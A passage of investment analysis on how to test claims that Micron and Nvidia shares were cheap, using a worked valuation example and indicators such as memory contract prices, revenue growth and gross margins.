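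The fall has some value as evidence, because prices sometimes contain information that analysts have missed. In 2018, Micron's share price dropped months before its profits did. The fall was also a real loss for anyone who had to sell. But someone who calls a stock cheap at 13 times earnings can call it even cheaper at 11 or 9. Since no fall in price can count against that claim, it has to be tested against profits.

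Micron's next quarterly results are a weak test because almost everyone already expected them to be good. The company had forecast earnings of about $38 a share for the quarter to November. Prices in new memory contracts for 2027 and 2028 would be more informative, as would any attempt by customers to renegotiate their take-or-pay agreements. In the worked example, if Micron's profit settled at $30 a share after two years at $200, the shares were worth $595 in October, and a buyer at $878.84 paid almost 50% too much. If profit settled at $100 a share, the shares were worth $1,174 and Arya was right, regardless of how their price moved in November.

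For Nvidia, the most useful evidence would be whether revenue grows by close to 75% in the year to January 2028 and whether the gross margin recovers from 71% or 72%. Large write-offs on its supply commitments, or late payments from customers, would suggest that Nvidia had mistaken a temporary shortage for lasting demand. A restatement of past profits would be worse for the argument, because the shares would never have been as cheap as they looked.
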